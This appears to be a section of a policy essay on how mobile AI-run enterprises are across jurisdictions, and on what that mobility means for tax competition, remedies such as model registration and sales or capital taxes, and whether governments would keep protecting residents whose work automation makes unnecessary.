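An enterprise that moves abroad may still be within reach of American law. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) examined 775 data centre projects outside the United States. Among projects with a reported AI use, American companies operated 27 percent of the projects, which accounted for 56 percent of the investment. The US government can give orders to those companies wherever their servers are. The figures are approximate, since Richardson and colleagues could not identify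 an operator for about half of the 775 projects.

These limits would weaken if chips became plentiful or small models became good enough for most work. A model that runs on ordinary hardware might already be good enough for bookkeeping.

### Data and distance

The enterprise holds the accounts of German shops, including their customers' names and bank details. EU law lets a company send personal data abroad only if the data stays protected there. But the owner could move the charter to another country and keep the processing in Frankfurt. Data rules therefore restrict where the enterprise can do its computing more than where it can be chartered, and they will matter less if more countries accept one another's privacy laws.

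Distance also causes delay. Luo and Yang (2026), in *AI Inference as Relocatable Electricity Demand*, suggest that live chat can tolerate a delay of 100 to 300 milliseconds, and background agents 5 to 60 seconds. If each exchange with a distant data centre adds 250 milliseconds, one exchange uses most or all of the time allowed for live chat, but ten add only 2.5 seconds to a background task such as bookkeeping.

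Luo and Yang chose these limits as illustrations and did not measure real services. They also note that moving work between regions has other drawbacks, such as network fees and repeated computation when the new server lacks the agent's recent working memory. Still, delay alone would not prevent a bookkeeping agent from moving out of Germany.

### Premises, suppliers and customers

The bookkeeping enterprise has no premises, but to move, a shop such as Andon Market would have to get out of its lease, fit out a new site and hire new staff. Robots could do the staff's work, but the owner would still have to ship them.

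Suppliers and lenders care about where they can sue. Suppose an AI-run wholesaler buys goods for €100,000 on credit and resells them for €110,000. The supplier thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the wholesaler won't pay. It expects to recover 80 percent of the debt in a court it trusts, but only 20 percent in an unfamiliar one. If the wholesaler moves out of reach of the trusted court, the supplier's expected loss rises from €1,000 to €4,000, so it may charge €3,000 more. A profit tax 15 points lower would save the wholesaler only €1,500 on its €10,000 profit.

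The wholesaler could avoid the extra charge by paying in advance, or reduce it by agreeing to arbitration in London and keeping some assets there. A jurisdiction with trusted courts is therefore better at keeping companies that need credit than companies that have cash. Such courts also help explain why Delaware can charge more than its rivals.

Customers are the hardest thing for an AI-run enterprise to move. If an AI-run bookkeeping firm that serves German shops relocates abroad, the shops will stay in Germany. The firm can serve them from anywhere, but it must follow German rules on the services it sells there or lose the business.

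The argument that AI-run enterprises can easily choose their jurisdiction is largely right for a single online business. It is much weaker for AI-run business as a whole, which can move no faster than new chips and power become available worldwide.

### How much greater mobility would lower the tax

In the formula for the tax that competing governments settle on, a smaller b means capital responds more strongly to tax differences. The table assumes ten jurisdictions and, as before, that a unit of public revenue is worth 1.5 units of private income.

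| Value of b | Capital a jurisdiction lacks if it taxes 0.01 above average | Tax on which all settle |
|---|---|---|
| First value | 3.3 percent | 0.111 |
| Half | 6.7 percent | 0.056 |
| A tenth | 33 percent | 0.011 |

Once all jurisdictions set the same tax, each has as much capital as before, so revenue falls in proportion to the tax. If b falls to a tenth of its original value, governments collect a tenth as much from capital.

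This assumes that all capital becomes more mobile, but AI-run enterprises might hold only part of it. Suppose they hold a tenth of all capital, and that tenth responds ten times as strongly to tax as the rest. If governments have to tax all capital at one rate, the formula gives a rate of 0.058, which nearly halves the tax on all capital. If AI-run enterprises hold only 1 percent, the rate is 0.102, so they have little effect while they hold so little capital.

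Governments could instead charge two rates, which would settle at 0.111 for ordinary capital and 0.011 for AI-run enterprises. They would then collect 0.101 per unit of capital overall, compared with 0.058 at a single rate. This gives them a reason to offer AI-run enterprises a special low rate, much as Finland does for highly paid newcomers. But ordinary firms would then have a reason to put an AI agent nominally in charge to qualify for it.

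Nobody has measured how mobile AI-run enterprises are. *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (2026), which simulates tax competition, notes that standard models treat the mobility of capital as a fixed constant. Governments can influence it, however. *Extensions to the Wealth Tax Neutrality Framework* cites work by Kleven and colleagues showing that people's response to taxes depends partly on how much countries coordinate and how easy it is to evade tax.

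The best evidence would come from a tax change that affects AI-run enterprises in one place but not in a similar place nearby. Virginia's new tax on data centres' electricity may provide some. If operators pass the tax on to customers, cloud companies' records would show how much work those customers move to other states. Researchers would need to measure movements of charters and reported profit separately, because a company can move either without moving its computing. They would also need to compare AI-run firms with human-run firms in the same trade, since an online bookkeeper with human staff may also move quite easily.

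### A simulation of a more mobile owner

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) simulates a country, modelled on Britain, where AI does most office work and a foreign company owns the AI. The owner charges a licence fee worth about 13 percent of the country's output. Ordinary corporate tax misses the fee because local businesses deduct it as a cost. The simulated government can respond with a 10 percent levy on the value of AI services in the country and a 30 percent tax on the fee when it is sent abroad.

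Moving the servers abroad did not reduce the revenue from either tax. Wossnig then let the owner book part of the fee through a low-tax country. As the owner became more mobile, the government's revenue fell from about 7.6 to 5.3 percent of output. The foreign share of the country's capital rose from about 34 to 48 percent, because the owner reinvested the tax it had saved.

Neither tax depends on where the computing happens, so the result for servers follows from the design of the taxes, as Wossnig acknowledges. The loss of revenue is more informative, but it depends on the assumed size of the licence fee and on an estimate of how readily ordinary multinationals shift profit, and AI-run enterprises might shift more. The 30 percent tax is also higher than tax treaties usually allow. The simulation has only one government setting taxes, so it shows what a mobile owner could cost a country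 but not whether countries would undercut one another.

### Which remedies carry over

Market-access rules should work on AI-run enterprises almost as well as on carmakers, as long as buyers can tell who has complied. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes that developers register their most advanced models before offering them in a country, and tell the government what they know about the risks. Business customers that used an unregistered model would face penalties, much as employers do if they fail to check that someone may legally work. Hadfield also proposes registration for AI agents. Under such a rule, a German shop would have to turn away an unregistered bookkeeping agent, wherever the agent's company was chartered.

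The penalties would apply only to commercial buyers, so an enterprise that sold to households could escape them. It is also unclear whether the rule should cover a business that downloads an open-weight model for its own use. Registration in Germany would not help the enterprise's underpaid contractors in other countries.

A tax charged where customers live has the same advantage, because the enterprise cannot move its customers. Britain has charged a 2 percent tax on some digital companies' revenue since 2020. Revenue is harder to shift than profit, but taxing it can be harsh. At 2 percent, an enterprise with sales of €1 million and a profit of €50,000 would owe €20,000, or 40 percent of its profit, and one with the same sales that made a loss would still owe €20,000. Enterprises might also pass the tax on to customers.

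Taxes on resident owners suit countries where many owners live, such as the United States, but raise little in a country whose AI services belong to foreigners. Tax officials also have to know who the owner is. Knobel, in *When AI runs a company, who is the beneficial owner?*, considers companies that a person sets up but leaves entirely to AI, and others that AI might set up on its own. Officials can tax a founder who still collects the profits, but if nobody owns the company, there is no owner to tax. This is a good reason to let only people and existing companies register new ones.

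The global minimum tax would need changes to cover AI-run enterprises, because its revenue threshold is far above the revenue of any such enterprise today. The rules count a parent company and its subsidiaries together, but a person who directly owned a thousand small AI-run companies might stay below the threshold. Lowering it would cover more AI-run companies but would also burden many ordinary firms with paperwork.

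A country could refuse to recognise foreign companies run by AI. The historian Yuval Noah Harari opposed Argentina's plan partly because nobody can send an AI to prison, so it might take risks that a human manager would avoid, according to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*. President Milei replied, in Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026), that recognition helps victims because it gives them a company whose assets they can claim and which can be legally dissolved.

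Milei's reply works only if the company has assets. A court that didn't recognise the company might hold its owner personally liable, which would help victims more if they could find the owner. A better rule might be to recognise a foreign AI-run company only if it has enough capital or insurance and names someone victims can sue. EU members generally have to recognise one another's companies, so they could apply this condition more easily to companies from outside the EU.

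### When the customers are AI-run too

Remedies based on sales depend on customers staying where they are. A German shop cannot move to Delaware to buy from an unregistered bookkeeper, but an AI-run customer might.

Suppose a data supplier earns €50 million a year from customers in Europe, and complying with European rules would cost it €20 million a year. It complies because leaving would cost more. Now suppose AI-run firms account for nine-tenths of those earnings and can buy through companies outside Europe. If the supplier stops selling in Europe, it loses only the other €5 million, so it leaves.

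A tax on sales to people would hold up better. A shop's prices cover its €1,000 bookkeeping bill, which includes whatever the bookkeeper paid its own AI-run suppliers, so a tax on the shop's sales covers their work too. The tax fails only if a smaller share of what AI-run firms produce is sold to people, for example because the firms keep spending their profits on more computing. If sales to people fell from 80 to 20 percent of output, a 10 percent tax on those sales would raise 2 percent of output instead of 8. Falling wages could have a similar effect, because people would have less to spend.

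AI-run firms that traded only with one another would still need chips, electricity and land. Faivre and Cen (2026) warn in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that companies may respond to a tax on electricity or water by moving their computing to wherever the tax is lowest. This would be harder if the main host countries acted together. Five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so a few governments could tax most of it. The United States would have to be one of them, and it has already obtained an exemption for its companies from much of the global minimum tax.

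A country that can connect data centres quickly has some bargaining power even without an agreement. Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise governments to offer faster approval instead of tax cuts, and only to projects that meet conditions such as using clean energy or committing to pay tax.

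## Whether governments would protect residents whose work they no longer need

A country that can connect data centres quickly can ask for a lot in return, but its government has to want to use that bargaining power for its residents. In earlier races, governments had practical reasons to look after people, because they needed workers' taxes and skills and because workers could strike. The compensation argument for welfare states relies on these reasons. If AI did most of the work, governments could lose many of them.

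### The argument from dependence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people influence the economy and the state partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because neither can run without them. A finance minister who wants more revenue has a reason to pay for schools, because educated workers earn more and pay more tax. A president who wants to crush a protest needs soldiers, who can refuse. If AI did the work of taxpayers, soldiers and officials, people could keep all their legal rights and still lose much of their influence.

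A government could stop needing its residents' work without anyone intending it. A ministry that replaces its clerks with AI may only be trying to save money, and a company that does the same may only be keeping up with a competitor.

*The intelligence curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI to oil. Some countries rich in oil or minerals are poorer and less free than one would expect, a pattern known as the resource curse. One explanation is that a government with an oil field gains little by educating its citizens. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a similar effect on companies and governments, which would invest in chips and power stations because people no longer offered a good return. Competition could make this worse. A country that taxed AI to pay its citizens an income might fall behind one that spent the money on more AI, so even a generous government might decide against the payments.

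These arguments depend on AI taking over most work, including much of the work of governing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while people did half the work, governments would still need them.

### How protections could erode

The process could start with companies that automate more than is good for them. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models workers as customers too. Suppose a firm saves $35,000 a year by replacing a worker, who then spends $17,500 less on the industry's products. If ten firms share the lost sales equally, the firm that replaced the worker loses only $1,750, so it goes ahead. In the model, an industry with these figures and very many firms automates twice as many tasks as would maximise its total profit. A tax on profits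 does not help, because replacing another worker is still profitable after tax.

Labour protections would then come under pressure even if no company could move abroad. When a government makes dismissals harder, employers can use AI instead of hiring, so the government may loosen its labour law to save jobs. Unions could do little to prevent this, because a strike does not stop a warehouse that runs without staff. As the number of employees falls, the labour inspectorate's budget also becomes easier to cut.

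How much welfare a government can provide depends on its budget. Suppose AI replaces 200,000 of a country's million workers, each of whom earned €40,000, and the government had collected 35 percent of their pay in taxes and contributions. It loses €2.8 billion a year in revenue and pays another €2.4 billion in benefits if each displaced worker claims €12,000. Their employers save €8 billion in wages. Even if the AI costs nothing and the whole saving becomes profit, a 15 percent tax on it raises only €1.2 billion, which leaves a gap of €4 billion. Closing the gap would take a 65 percent tax on the new profit. If the government fears that such a tax would drive the companies away, it may let inflation erode benefits instead.

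*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models a milder version of this problem for the European Union. In the main scenario, automation raises value added by 12 percent but shifts income from labour to capital, which governments tax more lightly. Automating public services saves money, but if those services expand with demand, the lost tax revenue exceeds the savings in all but two member states. The fiscal pressure is greater if foreigners own the new capital. The model leaves out unemployment, so it probably understates the problem.

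A government short of money may also replace inspectors and auditors with AI, perhaps bought from companies it is supposed to oversee. The rules would stay the same, but fewer officials would understand them well enough to notice a bad decision, and fewer could refuse an order or warn the public. Residents could lose protection through these changes even if a minister had a sensible reason for each one and never chose to abandon them.

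### If hosting capital brings no wages

Automation also gives governments less reason to compete for capital. When an enterprise that employs nobody leaves, residents lose no wages. In the basic model of tax competition, each unit of a tax increase costs a jurisdiction's residents K(N−1)/N in wages and K/N in income from their savings. Suppose they no longer receive any wages, or any of the land rents that extra capital would push up. They then lose only K/N, and the government raises its tax until

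L × (K − t(N−1)/(Nb)) = K/N

Solving for t gives

t = bK(LN−1)/(L(N−1))

The table uses ten jurisdictions, L = 1.5 and, in the first row, bK = 0.3, as before.

| Mobility of capital | Tax if capital brings wages | Tax if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 0.111 | 0.311 |
| Twice as high | 0.056 | 0.156 |
| Ten times as high | 0.011 | 0.031 |

Without wages, governments settle on a tax almost three times as high as the original 0.111. But if capital also becomes ten times as mobile, the tax falls to 0.031. The two effects cancel out if capital becomes 2.8 times as mobile.

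The higher tax in the first row does not fully make up for the lost wages. If K is 1, residents lose 0.15 in wages and land rents and 0.20 in income from their savings. They gain 0.20 in public revenue, which is worth 0.30 to them, so they are still 0.05 worse off.

The calculation assumes that extra capital still adds less and less to output, perhaps because power or customers run short. It also assumes that money that once went to local workers and landowners now goes to people elsewhere, such as a company's foreign owners. Residents are assumed to still own an equal share of the world's capital; if they owned none, the tax would be 0.333. Most importantly, the calculation assumes that the government still spends its revenue on residents, which Drago and Laine doubt.

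In this version of the model, revenue is the only reason to attract capital, but governments have others. They may want data centres within their borders so that no rival can cut off access, and politicians may want campaign money from the owners. If officials value each unit of capital at an extra 0.3 for such reasons, the tax falls from 0.311 to 0.111, as it would if capital still brought wages.

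Evidence is mixed on whether governments bid less for capital that brings few jobs. Delaware competes hard for corporate charters, which bring it fees but few jobs. American states also competed hard for data centres until several stopped in 2026.

Protections follow the same logic as taxes. In the example of East and West, if jobs made up half of each side's 6 points of business, automation would leave East only 3 points to win, too few to justify dropping a protection worth 4. But if officials in East no longer depended on residents and counted those 4 points as only 2, they would drop it. Automation reduces the gain from undercutting a rival, but it may also make governments care less about what their residents lose. Protections are in danger if the second effect outweighs the first.

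### Evidence from oil states

Oil states offer a partial test of what governments do when they do not need most people's work. Many studies link oil to autocracy, weak public administration, civil conflict and slower growth, as Smith and Waldner explain in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*. But Australia, Canada and Britain earned a lot from natural resources and stayed democratic.

*Rethinking the Rentier States and Democracy* (Ajili and HasaniChenar, 2022) compares Norway with Saudi Arabia. Norway had been a democracy for decades when it found oil in 1969. It puts its oil revenue into a public fund and spends only a small part of the fund each year. Saudi Arabia was an absolute monarchy before it found oil and still is. The countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot prove that Norway's institutions caused the different outcomes.

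*Natural Resources and Institutional Development* (Wiens, 2013) presents a model in which leaders who face few limits on their power before they rely on resource revenue have little reason to accept new limits afterwards. This suggests that today's democracies are better placed than most oil states were, and that they should act before they depend on AI for revenue. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the tokens that AI models process, also argues for acting early.

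Norway is weaker evidence than it seems that governments would protect residents whose work they no longer need. It has shown that a democracy can handle a large income from oil, but its government still taxes wages, and its hospitals and shipyards still need workers.

Some autocracies with oil also provide for their people. In *From rents to welfare*, Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were very poor around 1970, and both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Deaths of young children per 1,000 births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. *Position* is badly wrong about Oman when it claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.

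Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by what rulers feared. Oman's sultan faced an armed rebellion in the 1960s and 1970s and used welfare to win people over. Eibl and Hertog also compared many countries and found that threats to overthrow the central government led to more welfare in oil-rich states. They found no such effect in states without oil, or for other kinds of rebellion. If they are right, people whose work the government does not need may still get welfare because they could revolt. Machines that did the work of police and soldiers would weaken that protection too.

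AI also differs from oil in who receives the money. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, the economist Hazem Beblawi defined oil states' income, known as rent, as money that comes from outside, takes little work to earn and goes mainly to the government. AI profits go to companies first. Norway can tax oil companies' profits at 78 percent because oil fields cannot be moved. A government that relied on AI companies for revenue would need its workers less, but would also have to keep those companies from leaving.

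### A capital tax that nobody could avoid

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) propose to solve that problem with a tax that countries would impose together. Today, extra machines make workers more valuable because someone has to run them. They predict that if robots and AI could do every job, this would stop and nearly all income would go to the owners of capital. Wealth is distributed much less equally than income. On the Gini scale, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything), American incomes before redistribution score 0.42 and American wealth scores 0.75. They conclude that a steep tax on large fortunes would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme.

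They expect full automation to make such a tax harder for one country to collect. Investors rarely move old equipment, but they can put new equipment elsewhere. Suppose an investor has $1 million in each of two countries, and one of them raises its tax. If the investments earn 5 percent a year and the investor puts all the earnings from both into the other country, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after a little more than eight years. If they earn 100 percent a year, this takes less than one year. Machines may also wear out or become obsolete sooner, and some could eventually operate at sea or in space, outside any country's territory.

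Robot factories could also work in places without skilled workers. In the model, this would make b smaller, because a shortage of workers is one reason extra capital in one place adds less and less. The automation that removes wages would therefore also make capital more mobile, so the bottom row of the table may be a better guide than the top one.

Tax havens would also be harder to punish. Most have small economies today because they have few people, so larger countries can penalise them without much harm to themselves. If capital could produce without workers, the country that attracted the most capital might outgrow all the others and threaten them. Trammell and Patel have some hope that AI might help governments detect cheating and commit to punishing it. That is a weak basis for a plan, given that the United States won an exemption from much of a 15 percent minimum tax.

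The economist Brian Albrecht disputes both the prediction and the remedy. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he accepts that owners of capital may receive a larger share of income but doubts that workers' share will fall to zero. For that to happen, machines would have to match people at every task, or capital would have to keep earning more than savers demand, no matter how much of it there was. For example, if a chip loses 30 percent of its value each year and savers want a 3 percent return, each additional chip would always have to earn at least 33 percent a year.

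Albrecht argues that a worldwide tax on capital returns would stop capital from moving but could not stop people from saving less. If savers want 4 percent after tax and governments take half of the return, only projects that earn at least 8 percent go ahead. The tax is meant to help workers, but it leaves them with fewer machines to work with, which lowers their wages.

This objection is serious while most people still live on wages, but it weakens as wages shrink, because people then have less pay to lose and more to gain from the revenue. Trammell and Patel accept that their tax would slow growth but think it worthwhile anyway. Albrecht also mentions taxes on land and consumption as alternatives. Trammell and Patel answer that natural resources, including land, earn at most about 5 percent of world income, so a tax on them cannot raise more than that.

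In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson is more hopeful that people will keep earning money from things like writing and video, though he admits this might be wishful thinking.

### Taxing consumption, then AI systems

Governments could reduce their dependence on mobile capital by taxing what people buy. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, recommend relying more on such taxes as wages shrink. They warn that the taxes rich countries depend on may raise less just when more people need help. They would tax final services, such as an AI tutor for a family, but not AI that businesses use as productive capital, such as a system that designs parts for a factory.

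Korinek and Lockwood's second stage begins when AI systems produce most of the economy's output and also keep most of it, so a tax on people's purchases raises little. They compare taxing these systems to deciding how many fish to catch. If the systems hold resources worth 100 that grow by 10 percent a year, a tax of 10 a year keeps the total at 100. A tax of 5 lets the total grow, so people could collect more later. The right rate depends on how much people care about the future and on whether governments can still make powerful AI systems pay, which the dependence argument gives reason to doubt.

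A country whose AI belongs to foreigners may face this problem much sooner. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) point out in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that residents lose the income whether it goes to owners abroad or stays with autonomous AI. Taxing robots would not make up for this loss. In Wossnig's simulation of Britain, a 15 percent tax on income from robots raised revenue equal to about 1.5 percent of output but could not be levied on licence fees paid to foreign AI companies.

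Growiec and colleagues favour giving everyone a share of the capital, or an income funded by taxes on it. Faivre and Cen describe a similar bill, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders, that would require large AI companies to make a one-time transfer of stock to start a public wealth fund. A shareholder receives dividends wherever a company puts its servers, so a fund is less exposed to tax competition than an annual tax. But only a country with authority over the companies can demand the stock.

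### Votes without economic leverage

Governments have created new taxes and benefits after earlier economic upheavals. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, lists the welfare state, income tax and value added tax as examples, and notes that some came late. But governments made these changes when they needed workers and, in wartime, soldiers.

Some scholars think democracy spread because industry gave workers economic power. Trammell and Patel reply that people can also have power through their ability to cause destruction, and that societies could find ways to keep power widely shared. They compare such efforts to exercise, which people took up after they stopped doing physical work. The comparison is weak because anyone can decide on their own to exercise, whereas sharing power requires the agreement of those who have it. Power based on threats of destruction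 would also endanger everyone.

Pensioners are better evidence that votes can protect people who do not work. In the United States, public pensions rise automatically with prices, while cash aid for poor families reaches far fewer of them than it once did. Neither group has much economic leverage, but pensioners are numerous, vote often and have the sympathy of younger people who expect to retire one day. If AI displaced most workers, those workers would also be numerous, and people still employed would have reason to fear losing their own jobs. The November 2026 ballot measures on data centres also show that voters will turn away investment when they see little benefit in it.

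Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less. Alaska shows how that could happen in a democracy funded largely by oil. The state has no income tax and pays each resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund. Voters have kept the dividend in place but have not protected its size. In 2016, after oil prices fell, the governor cut it by about half, and legislators have usually set it below the old formula since then.

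Voters may also side with companies whose taxes fund their public services. In 2020 Alaskans rejected a higher tax on the state's largest oil fields by about 58 percent to 42, after oil companies backed a campaign warning that the increase would reduce jobs and investment. Those companies could not move the oil fields, so a threat to leave would be more believable from companies whose main assets were software.
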